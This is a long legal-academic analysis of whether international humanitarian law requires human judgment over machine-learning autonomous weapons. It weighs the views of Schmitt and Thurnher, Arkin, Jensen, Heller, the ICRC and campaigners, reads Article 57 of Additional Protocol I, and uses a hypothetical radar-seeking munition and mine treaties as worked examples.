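Attackers are rarely certain about a target. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law permits some doubt, but not enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. As a rule of thumb for machines, they propose that a weapon should hold fire if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would.

Engineers could approximate this by giving values to what the sensors detect. A small figure might be a child, so its size would lower the probability that it is a combatant, while firing a gun would raise it. A person would then set the level of doubt at which the weapon holds fire, and could allow more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. The weapon could also wait for more information, because it has no life to protect.

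A learned weapon such as the radar munition complicates this scheme, because nobody assigns a value to each clue and a person sets only the threshold *τ*. A score of 0.95 means 5 per cent doubt only if about 95 in 100 signals with that score really come from enemy radars. Suppose that was true in tests where half of all signals came from enemy radars, so the odds at that score were 19 to 1. In a port where only one signal in 50 comes from an enemy radar, the odds at the same score fall to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 per cent, even if each type of signal looks exactly as it did in the tests. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that nobody may use a weapon where its preset threshold is unreasonable. That is correct, but applying this rule requires a commander who knows roughly what is transmitting in the port.

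Schmitt and Thurnher also rely on advance decisions for proportionality. They think software could carry out the procedure armed forces already use to estimate collateral damage, which is based on a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likely presence of civilians. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the state of the war. For example, destroying a command post is worth more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat.

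Schmitt and Thurnher therefore suggest that a person set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. In intense fighting, they consider one civilian death for one enemy tank generally reasonable. If destroying a tank would not justify even one death at that stage, the commander should not launch a weapon set to allow one. Commanders might adjust the limit before launch or by radio, and later software might raise it automatically, for instance when it detects a concentration of tanks. Whether any such number can capture proportionality is a separate dispute. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well on their own.

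In their account, the machine applies "shut-down criteria", and people make the subjective judgments behind them. Someone chooses the values for those criteria, and a commander who understands both the weapon and the values decides whether to launch it in a particular place. The legal test is whether that decision was reasonable. It generally becomes less reasonable as time passes since the last human input, because civilians' movements change and the settings go out of date. This is close to the US position. The main difference is that Schmitt and Thurnher describe in more detail how a person's legal judgment could become a setting in software.

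### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already designed software to enforce limits of this kind. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin described an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. Another part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and before the weapon fires, the governor checks the proposal against constraints that people have written from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The attack goes ahead only if no rule prohibits it and at least one rule requires it. The governor also looks for a weapon and a firing position that would keep the estimated civilian harm acceptable, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

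Arkin's team built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because its rules protected the site. The demonstration showed that software can apply written prohibitions consistently once it has the relevant facts. Because the simulation supplied those facts, the demonstration left open whether a weapon could establish them in a real war.

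Engineers could add a governor to the radar munition and check every rule in it. But if the trained model labels a fishing boat's navigation set as an air-defence radar, the governor will apply the rules for air-defence radars and allow the strike. To detect the error, it would need independent information, such as a chart of shipping lanes.

### Jensen's case against the focus on human control

Schmitt and Thurnher leave the decisive judgments to people, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law does not require this. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, considers it a mistake to fixate on the amount of human control, because what matters is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Jensen reads the treaty rules on precautions as prescribing an analysis that machines may one day perform as well as people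 or better. He would therefore change the legal standard from the "best application humanly possible" to the "best application possible".

Jensen is more permissive than the United States about who makes the judgment but demands more of the weapon. A US commander may launch a munition that cannot assess proportionality, because the commander has already assessed it. Jensen holds that states may use an autonomous weapon only if it can apply precautions, including distinction, and can cancel or suspend an attack when new evidence requires it. The radar munition that searches without a data link would fail this test unless it could detect by itself that the radar had moved into a hospital courtyard. Jensen thus comes closest to saying that technical research can make machine-learning weapons lawful without human judgment, but only if they are far more capable than this munition.

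Jensen also has to explain why the Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen reads the phrase broadly, extending responsibility from the people who execute an attack to commanders at every level and those who develop, review and approve the weapon. To show that control is already spread out, Jensen borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot cannot see the target through bad weather and relies on the briefing and the aircraft's computer. The pilot performs no legal analysis, but a targeting team that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target beforehand. The example therefore shows people sharing the judgment more than doing without it.

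Jensen's companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, concludes that the law does not currently require a person to select and engage targets, because states have reached no consensus on the role of human decisions. This argument is persuasive if such a requirement would be a new customary rule, since new custom needs broad agreement. It is weaker if the Protocol already implies the requirement, because disagreement about a treaty's meaning does not by itself favour the more permissive reading.

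The United States does not fully support Jensen either. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". But Ney was talking about control, not the legal judgments that the United States reserves for commanders.

In a related argument, Hua contends that human control of weapons that learn may become unnecessary for compliance with the law, or even hinder it. Hua would rely on preventive safeguards rather than assume that more control is always better.

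### Can a machine's output be reasonable?

Lawyers usually assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. Masahiro Kurosaki, another scholar on whom Jensen relies, argues that this standard is a product of history and not intrinsically tied to commanders' own judgment. One way to apply it to a machine might be Schmitt and Thurnher's rule of thumb, which is to compare the weapon's choice with the one a reasonable attacker would make on the same information.

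That comparison is useful to engineers, but it does not fully match the legal test, because proportionality depends on the harm the attacker reasonably expected. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes 15 has not broken the rule if five would not have been excessive. A model that scores a radar signal does not estimate how many people live nearby unless engineers have added that estimate.

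Schmitt and Thurnher largely avoid this problem by assessing the commander's decision to launch. A theory that removes the commander's judgment needs a substitute, perhaps the weapon's expected performance measured in testing. Kurosaki claims only that the standard "could be subject to adaptation". This is better support for changing how lawyers apply the standard than for the view that they already apply it to machines.

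### As good as which human?

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) gives the most developed argument based on machines performing as well as human soldiers or better. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, contends that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and controls fear and anger, while real soldiers make many errors, especially under stress. Much of the law also depends on visible signs rather than intentions. For example, a soldier surrenders by raising both hands or waving a white flag, and a warship by ceasing fire and lowering its flag.

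Heller admits that this does not cover every case. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother says nothing that reveals the game, Heller accepts that a person would be better able than a machine to recognise it as play. But a person may still fail to recognise it, and an exhausted, terrified recruit might shoot.

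In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to critics, Heller (2025) restates the standard as "strictly relational". A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with IHL there at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this might take decades or never happen.

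The words "in a particular combat situation" are essential. Suppose people attack the wrong target in 3 per cent of strikes everywhere, while a machine does so in 1 per cent of strikes in deserts and 8 per cent in ports. If four-fifths of the strikes take place in deserts, the machine's average is 2.4 per cent, which is better than people's overall, even though the machine is much worse in ports. Heller's test would rule out using it there if the state treats ports as a separate situation.

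It is less clear which humans the machine must match. Heller's phrase "human soldiers" suggests ordinary soldiers, with their usual failings. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasonable attacker may be a higher standard, because a mistake can be common without being reasonable. Neither standard requires the machine to match the best soldier.

A person who uses the same software is a harder standard for an autonomous weapon to meet than a person working alone. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that armed forces mostly combine people and AI, so the useful question is how these combinations perform. Schmitt and Thurnher's own account of precautions supports this kind of comparison. They say the law forbids an autonomous weapon if a readily available human-controlled one would cause less collateral damage, without lowering the chance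 of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

In the earlier example, the radar munition had an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match per flight. If an operator with a data link caught half of the false matches, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Where the link was feasible, the attacker would have to use it, even if the munition alone did better than an unaided pilot. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that enemies can jam such links and that people may be too slow. The same rule would count against using an operator who made the results worse.

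Bo adds that states have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be, and that comparable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller accepts that nobody can fully reproduce combat in an experiment, but points to psychological studies and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The burden of proof would help, because a state without good evidence could not use the weapon, but in practice states review their own weapons.

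The critics also doubt the evidence about machines. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, warn that developers tend to build and test these systems on limited or inappropriate data, and Bo notes that accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to new circumstances. Heller replies that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, or expose them to a realistic fear of death, whereas developers can train a machine on far more situations. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect testing, but the errors differ in scale. A soldier's misjudgment usually affects one engagement. If a fixed model mistakes a common fishing-boat radar for a military one, every munition carrying it is likely to repeat the mistake until somebody notices.

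Heller says that these disagreements are empirical, and would support a ban if autonomous weapons could not outperform soldiers. Some critics would still oppose autonomous weapons that did. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shereshevsky and Shany (2025) set out the claim that such weapons could cause less civilian harm than weapons operated by people, but their normative case against autonomous weapons does not depend on the weapons performing worse.

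## The case that only human control satisfies the law

Many opponents of autonomous weapons, including the ICRC, campaign groups and like-minded scholars, argue that people must keep control over the use of force. Heller treats the dispute largely as a question of performance, but part of the opponents' argument would apply even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Advocates of this position often fail to distinguish three arguments. The argument from opacity is that nobody can aim a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain. The argument from context is that the legal status of a target depends on circumstances that no target profile can list. The argument from duty is that legal duties fall on people, who cannot delegate their judgment to a device. Research could overcome the argument from opacity and part of the argument from context, but no technical result could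 overcome the argument from duty.

All three appear in the ICRC's 2025 position paper. The ICRC does not claim that the law already bans every autonomous weapon, and it describes current use as fairly restrained. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, military radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can step in. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC calls their consequences unacceptable. It worries that loitering munitions, swarms and AI-based targeting will weaken the existing limits.

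### Opacity

The argument from opacity starts from the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. To direct a weapon at a military objective, a person must be able to foresee what it will strike. Users who cannot understand, predict or explain a model's output cannot foresee this, which is why the ICRC speaks of "blind firing". Such a weapon should fail legal review, however careful its user might be. The ICRC adds that a state must repeat the review if a software change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, so continued learning in flight could invalidate a model's review.

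The ICRC extends the argument to complex swarms, groups of weapons whose interactions may produce behaviour that nobody designed. People can predict such behaviour only as a range of probabilities, so the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. This objection goes too far if it means that knowing the probabilities is never enough. Artillery shells scatter around the aiming point, but gunners can still use them lawfully because they know roughly how wide the scatter is. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks only that users predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". The better objection to a swarm is that nobody knows the probabilities, or that the possible outcomes vary too widely. A commander who knows that the radar munition has an 18 per cent chance of a false match can judge whether that is too high for a particular attack.

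The argument also treats explanation as being as necessary as prediction, although the ban does not. Gunners long used tables compiled from test shots to predict where a shell would land, even if they could not explain the airflow around it. Explanation matters more for a trained model because its behaviour can change abruptly when conditions differ from the tests. If engineers know that the radar munition relies mainly on the interval between pulses, they can foresee that it might mistake a new fishing-boat radar with a similar interval for a target. Otherwise, they may discover the problem only after a strike.

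The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs, whose users need to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because false signals can mislead a GPS-guided bomb and smoke can defeat a laser-guided one. It says users of an autonomous weapon similarly need to know how its sensors work, what its target profile is, and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect it, though not every calculation it makes. A commander could learn most of this about the radar munition, but nobody can write out its target profile in full.

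The claim that nobody can foresee what a learned weapon will strike is a factual one, so research could disprove it without any change in the law. Engineers might learn to explain a model's scores, or measure its errors well enough to make its behaviour predictable. They could also limit the damage an error can do. For example, a hand-written rule might block strikes on any signal outside the frequencies that enemy air-defence radars use. If the sensor and the rule worked, transmitters on other frequencies would be safe whatever score the model gave them. How far such methods work on real models is a technical question. The ICRC's position leaves open the possibility that they will, since it describes weapons that use machine learning as "likely" to be unpredictable and would ban weapons for being unpredictable, whatever software they use.

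### Context

Even if engineers could explain every score the radar munition produced, the argument from context would remain. The ICRC holds that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective call for assessments of context and values that people cannot reduce entirely to a formula. Its examples include a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera might record the same movements whatever the thief's motive, but the law still protects a thief who wants to sell the weapons for personal gain from attack, while one who means to help the other side in the war loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts.

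Objects raise similar problems. An object can be a military objective "by purpose" because of how the enemy intends to use it, and a sensor cannot detect that intention.

The argument is that what a force may attack depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike, which are too varied for anyone to list. An autonomous weapon, however, strikes whatever matches a general profile that people set beforehand. Its users can therefore be confident of attacking only lawful targets if they choose targets whose status is unlikely to change. For the ICRC, this rules out classifying most targets in advance, except to some extent military objectives by nature.

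The delay between activation and strike is part of the problem. Suppose troops are sleeping in a hotel and there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that they leave for good. The chance that the hotel is still a military objective is 90 per cent one hour after activation and about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) after six hours, even if the weapon recognises the hotel perfectly. A tank, by contrast, does not become a civilian object when its crew drives it away. This is why the ICRC wants to limit both the types of target and the duration of an operation.

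Technology could shorten the delay. A data link could update the weapon when the troops had left, or let an operator call off the strike. Better sensors might allow the weapon to check again just before impact. Machine learning also weakens the premise about lists, because a trained model can respond to patterns that nobody wrote down. The ICRC objects that legal assessments cannot be turned into numerical values and coded into a profile. This objection fits hand-written profiles better than learned ones, but it still applies somewhat to learned profiles, since a model trained on past cases may meet a situation unlike any of them. More than a decade ago, the roboticist Noel Sharkey made the related argument that computers had no usable definition of a civilian and lacked the common sense to make up for it.

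Better sensors would help less with other parts of the problem. The thief's motive may not be visible from the air, and a soldier looking at the same images would not know it either. The ICRC acknowledges that people already find such determinations complex. For these facts, the fair comparison is between what a soldier and a weapon would each do when in doubt, and engineers can set the weapon to hold fire. Proportionality is different because even complete information about the people near a target does not settle how much harm would be excessive. Someone has to choose the limit, and a model can at best reproduce choices that people have made.

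Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning and research organisation, is more sceptical about technology. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it argues that a system will probably never interpret contextual information about people as well as a person does. One reason it gives is that a police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being and so read the suspect's intentions. It calls many of its concerns about these weapons "intrinsic and immutable".

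This argument is partly a forecast about technology, and forecasts of what AI will never do have often been wrong. A system might also learn to infer intentions from behaviour without sharing human emotions. Human Rights Watch's better answer is that its objection based on human dignity would remain even if the technology overcame these difficulties.

### The holder of the duty

The argument from duty applies even to a faultless weapon. A radar munition might recognise every transmitter, have accurate data on who lived nearby and never cause excessive harm. On this argument, a force would still break the law if it let the munition attack without any person having assessed the attack.

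The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, an earlier position paper, sets out the reasoning. The rules of IHL address humans, who apply them and answer for violations. Combatants must make the judgments that the rules require, and the ICRC holds that they cannot pass this responsibility to a device or program. The 2025 paper adds that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through people's decisions and actions.

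The argument is that people have a duty to determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must make this determination themselves. A weapon's output is not a person's determination, so an attack that no person has assessed breaches the law, whatever its results. None of these premises concerns how well the weapon performs, so no technical advance could refute them. Opponents would have to show that the argument rests on a misreading of the law, as Jensen maintains, or persuade states to change the law.

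The weakest step in the argument from duty is the inference that whoever has a duty must carry it out in person. Taxpayers must file correct returns, but they may let software do the calculations as long as they answer for the errors. A judge who signed whatever verdict a program produced, however, would not have judged the case, even if every verdict were right. The argument works only if assessing an attack is more like reaching a verdict than filing a tax return. That is plausible for proportionality, since the treaty gives no formula for "excessive", but less plausible for whether a signal comes from a military radar, which is a factual question.

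The ICRC partly accepts this distinction. It allows machines to do technical tasks, but says people must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack. A commander could therefore rely on the munition's classification of radar signals after assessing how well it works in the area. Research can give the commander better evidence for this judgment but cannot replace it.

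The argument from duty therefore rules out less than it appears to. It counts against the sensor network that launches the munition automatically, at least if nobody assessed the possible attacks when switching the network on. It does not by itself rule out the munition that a commander sends to search a desert, because a person assessed the attack before launch. The United States also accepts most of the argument, since it holds that the rules bind people and that commanders must make the legal judgments.

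The ICRC and the United States differ more over what counts as an adequate judgment. The ICRC holds that the commander must be able to assess every strike the weapon might make. It also holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. The United States also recognises a continuing duty to take precautions, but gives commanders more freedom to decide what is feasible.

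In a 2012 article, *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgment, and that a person must determine that lethal force is legitimate in each case before a machine may initiate it. How strict this requirement is depends partly on when an attack begins. If it begins when the weapon is activated, a judgment made before launch might be enough.

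The ICRC cites a 2019 report in which the GGE affirmed that human judgment is "essential in order to ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and a 2022 joint statement in which 70 states made a similar point about human control, judgment and involvement. These are good evidence of wide agreement that people should judge, but weaker evidence for the argument from duty, because "in order to ensure" presents human judgment as a means of complying with the law. Someone who cared only about results could accept that as a description of today's technology and drop it when machines improved.

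### What the ICRC would prohibit and allow

The ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It thinks existing law already imposes strict limits but leaves some questions unanswered, and that states disagree about what those limits are. Its proposal would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

| Proposed rule | Effect on the radar munition |
|---|---|
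| No weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain | A model that learned in flight would probably fail; a fixed model might pass if its user could foresee what it would match |
| No weapons designed or used to target people directly | The munition passes, because its profile represents radar signals |
| Targets limited to military objectives by nature | It could search for military radars, but not for civilian radars that the enemy has taken over |
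| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | The commander would need a time limit, a bounded search area and a cap on how many munitions to launch |
| Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | An empty desert would qualify, but a port would not |
| Supervision and a means of deactivation as far as feasible, and otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralization | It would need a data link where feasible, or a reliable way of making itself harmless |

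Under this scheme, human judgment can come before activation, and the limits are meant to make that judgment possible. The ICRC's proposal is more permissive on one point than the US Senate committee's draft, which would require a means of intervention or termination. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC would accept a munition that nobody could recall, provided it effectively destroyed or neutralized itself.

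The hardest question in the scheme is whether a machine-learning weapon could meet the first rule. The radar munition satisfies the other limits fairly easily over a desert, but the ICRC lists machine-learning weapons as an example of systems likely to be unpredictable. A state that treated this example as a rule would ban the munition for using machine learning, while a state that tested whether users can foresee the weapon's effects would decide on evidence about the particular model.

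Some of these proposals go beyond present law. The ICRC says that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits. But its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the specific prohibitions and restrictions it proposes as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", and says that they should keep the GGE's text from merely repeating existing rules. A weapon that does not meet the ICRC's proposed limits is therefore not automatically unlawful today.

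The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. If used in swarms or on a large scale, these weapons might leave no survivors, which could breach the separate ban on denying quarter. These risks are strong reasons for a new ban, but they do not prove that every use would be unlawful.

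States have often banned or restricted weapons on similar grounds. They adopted rules on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. In 1997 an overwhelming majority agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them, but not anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is closer to the ICRC's scheme. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet conditions that include each submunition being able to detect and engage a single target object, and to self-destruct and self-deactivate electronically. The states that joined the convention thus accepted some sensor-based target selection within tight technical limits.

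The ICRC also points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned before anyone had fielded them. Early action is easier because no armed force has to give up a weapon it relies on. But the United States points out that early rules may block designs that would later harm fewer civilians. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could adapt to better technology, but its proposed ban on targeting people would not.

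### What campaigners ask beyond this

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), one of its founders. The coalition's *Our policies* calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Its examples include weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and weapons that could change their type of target during an operation without human approval. The treaty would also require users of other autonomous weapons to understand the weapon and the place where they intend to use it.

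This resembles the ICRC's proposal. Both would also ban weapons that target people, but Stop Killer Robots puts more weight on a moral objection. The campaign would prohibit these weapons "even when used with human control", because it holds that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) calls it morally unacceptable to let sensors and software determine who lives and who dies.

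No gain in accuracy could answer this objection. But the objection does not rest on distinction or proportionality, since IHL lets soldiers fire artillery at enemy troops they have never seen as individuals. It works better as a reason to change the law than as an account of current law. The ICRC shares the ethical concern but mostly leaves it out of its 2025 paper.

Campaigners also want people to exercise control closer to the time of the strike. In a statement to GGE consultations, Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that "absolute human control is not required", but said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". A switch that stops the weapon helps only if the operator has time to use it, and settings chosen in advance become less useful as time passes. Human Rights Watch did not specify how long before an attack would be too long. A ten-minute search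 for radars might meet its standard, but a day-long search without a data link presumably would not, even over a desert where the ICRC might allow it.

Human Rights Watch is also wary of the desert example. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that had them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on commanders to keep a weapon within a narrow setting, because it suggests that such restraint may not last once a state has the weapon. It does not show that the desert attack is unlawful, and a state could reply that it should punish misuse and keep the weapon.

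Campaigners also want the treaty to apply outside war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch credits Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, with first raising the human rights problem in a 2013 report. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, which is much stricter than the rule for attacking combatants. A weapon that cannot talk to a suspect or defuse a confrontation will have difficulty meeting that standard. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless they establish that using them conforms with the right to life. That condition leaves some room for evidence about performance, unlike the campaigners' proposed ban on targeting people.

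Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. Human Rights Watch says it would be difficult to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, or to sue its programmers or developers. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the GGE, concludes that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The US replies that states and commanders remain responsible. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it does not make commanders criminally liable for mistakes they could not have foreseen. Opaque weapons would widen this gap if their errors were more common or harder to foresee than those of other weapons, so research that made them more predictable would narrow it.

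### The text before states

The GGE's draft text contains several of the rules that the ICRC and campaigners want. According to the ICRC's August 2026 working paper, the draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It would also require human judgment and control, testing in realistic and variable conditions, and weapons whose functioning people can predict, trace and explain. But it does not ban weapons that target people, and it drops the rule in earlier versions that limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps while urging states to begin negotiations on the draft as it stood. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations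 a valuable framework.

The November review conference did not settle whether the instrument the GGE is now due to draft will be binding. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention, however, works by consensus. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council, in a statement published on November 24, that no weapon or method of war should take the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

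If the final instrument keeps the draft's present content, it will address the arguments from opacity and duty. It will address the argument from context less well, because it will lack the restriction to military objectives by nature, which is the ICRC's main way of ensuring that a target's status does not change between launch and strike. Commanders would have to judge for themselves which other targets were stable enough to leave to the weapon.

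## Does the law require a person to judge each attack?

Apart from the treaties on mines, international humanitarian law has no rules specifically about autonomous weapons, so any existing requirement of human judgment must come from its general provisions. The most promising is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. How much Article 57 requires of the person who launches a machine-learning weapon depends partly on when an attack begins, which the Protocol does not specify.

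### Who must judge under Article 57

Article 57 first requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Its second paragraph deals with attacks. Subparagraph (a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked", to choose their weapons with care and to refrain from disproportionate attacks. Subparagraph (b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify to whom this must become apparent or who must then act.

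"Those who plan or decide" plainly describes people, and the ICRC cites the phrase as an express reference to human assessment and decision-making. But subparagraph (a) sets duties for those people, and Article 57 does not state that every attack must have a person who plans or decides upon it. States can write such a rule when they want one. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A very literal reader could therefore conclude that subparagraph (a) does not apply to an attack that nobody planned or decided upon.

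That conclusion would defeat the purpose of the article, because a force could escape its duties by automating the decision. It is more sensible to treat whoever starts the process as the person who decides. For the sensor network that launches radar munitions automatically, that person would be the officer who switched it on, and the officer would have to verify in advance everything the network might attack. Article 57 therefore seems to require a person's judgment at some stage, but it is much less clear that it requires a judgment about each target.

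The phrase "the objectives to be attacked" is the best textual support for a duty to verify each target. A commander who sends the radar munition to search an area cannot verify a particular radar, because nobody yet knows which one it will hit. But the duty covers only what is feasible, and the commander can verify that anything that matches the target profile in that area during that hour will be a military radar. The ICRC accepts this kind of verification within narrow limits, but on its reading the commander may still have to choose a different weapon if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene or give civilians a warning.

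Subparagraph (b) raises a different difficulty because the people carrying out an ordinary attack are often the first to learn that something has changed, as when a pilot sees children beside the target. The radar munition has no pilot. If the crew of a surveillance drone sees the enemy drive the radar into a hospital courtyard, the change is apparent to the attacking force, which must call the munition off if it can. If only the munition's own camera records the courtyard, no person knows about it. Jensen, who wants autonomous weapons to be able to cancel their own attacks, would let software detect the change, and the subparagraph's wording is compatible with this because it does not mention people. The ICRC would regard such software as useful but insufficient, since it holds that technical features alone do not fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

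Read in isolation, subparagraph (b) would also favour a force that doesn't look, because nothing would become apparent to it. The ICRC avoids this result by reading the precautions together, so that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. On this reading, a force does not always break the law by using a weapon it cannot recall. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or so. A loitering munition may search for hours, and the facts are much more likely to change in that time.

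### When an attack begins

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. With a rifle, the decision to attack and the act of violence are almost simultaneous, so it rarely matters exactly when the attack began. With an autonomous weapon, hours may separate them, and the weapon may strike several times. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on whether the attack begins at activation or when a target triggers the weapon, and on whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole operation is one.

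| Reading | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation (the ICRC's view) | Before launch, judge every strike that could follow; then cancel or suspend if a strike would become unlawful |
| The whole operation is one attack that begins at activation | Before launch, judge the operation's total expected harm against its total advantage; then cancel or suspend the operation if that balance becomes unlawful |
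| Each strike is an attack that begins when the sensor finds a match | Depending on who bears the duties, either judge each target as the weapon finds it, or only take the precautions that apply before an attack |

Whether strikes count as separate attacks or as one operation matters most for proportionality. Suppose a commander sends out ten radar munitions and expects nine of them to hit radars in empty country. The tenth will probably hit a radar beside a block of flats and kill six residents. Six deaths might be excessive for one radar but acceptable for ten, so the commander may be able to launch all ten munitions if the operation is one attack. The ICRC would not allow this averaging. It would let the commander consider how much each strike helps to break a connected air-defence system, but the commander would still have to ask whether the tenth strike's contribution justified the six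 deaths. It also insists that an attack considered as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so a force could not treat a month of unrelated strikes as one attack.

If the attack begins only when the sensor finds a match, the law could be either very strict or very lax. Someone who thinks, as Asaro does, that a person must approve each use of lethal force would require a person to be present at that moment, which would rule out the radar search without a data link. Someone who thinks the rules bind only people might conclude that the launch was not yet an attack and that, by the time the attack began, no person was in a position to owe any duty.

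The lax version conflicts with the text of Article 57. Subparagraph (a) binds those who "plan" an attack, and planning comes before the attack, whenever the attack formally begins. A commander who launches the munition expecting it to find and strike a radar is planning an attack on any reading. The general duty of constant care also covers the whole operation. The moment the attack begins therefore matters less for verification and proportionality than for whether a judgment at launch is enough or someone must make another when the munition finds its target.

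The ICRC gives two reasons for choosing activation. The first is that people must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. This fits the ICRC's wider view but cannot be evidence for it, because it assumes that people must make the assessments. It also leaves out weapons with a supervisor, who could reassess the attack after launch. The second reason is that, under a 1996 treaty on mines, several of the rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone places the mine. This is better evidence, because states agreed to the treaty.

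### Mines as a precedent

No person assesses the target when a victim-triggered mine goes off. The person who lays it chooses the place, and whoever or whatever arrives later sets it off. If general law had always required a person to assess each target at the moment of the strike, every such mine would have been unlawful, and states would have had little reason to write detailed rules for using them.

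States began to write such rules in 1907, with a convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also bans anchored mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose, forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping, and requires precautions to protect peaceful navigation.

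The landmine rules of 1980 and 1996 are protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1996 protocol treats placing a mine much as general law treats an attack. Forces must direct mines at a military objective, must not place them if they can expect excessive civilian harm, and must give advance warning of any placement that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The protocol also requires measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limits how long certain mines may remain active. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines outright.

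This history is strong evidence against a general rule that a person must assess each target at the moment of the strike. The treaties of 1907, 1980 and 1996 all regulate the use of victim-triggered mines, which makes sense only if some uses were lawful. Even parties to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines may use anti-vehicle mines, which can destroy a truck that nobody has looked at. Some military powers have also declined to give up anti-personnel mines, which would be hard to explain if general law already prohibited them.

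The treaties can also be read as spelling out what general law already implied. States often write down rules that already bind them, because a specific rule is easier to teach and breaches of it are easier to prove. Much of the 1996 protocol consists of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, with the word "placement" where other treaties have "attack". The preamble to the 1997 ban cites the principle of distinction as one of its grounds. A treaty from 1907 also cannot settle the meaning of an article that states adopted 70 years later.

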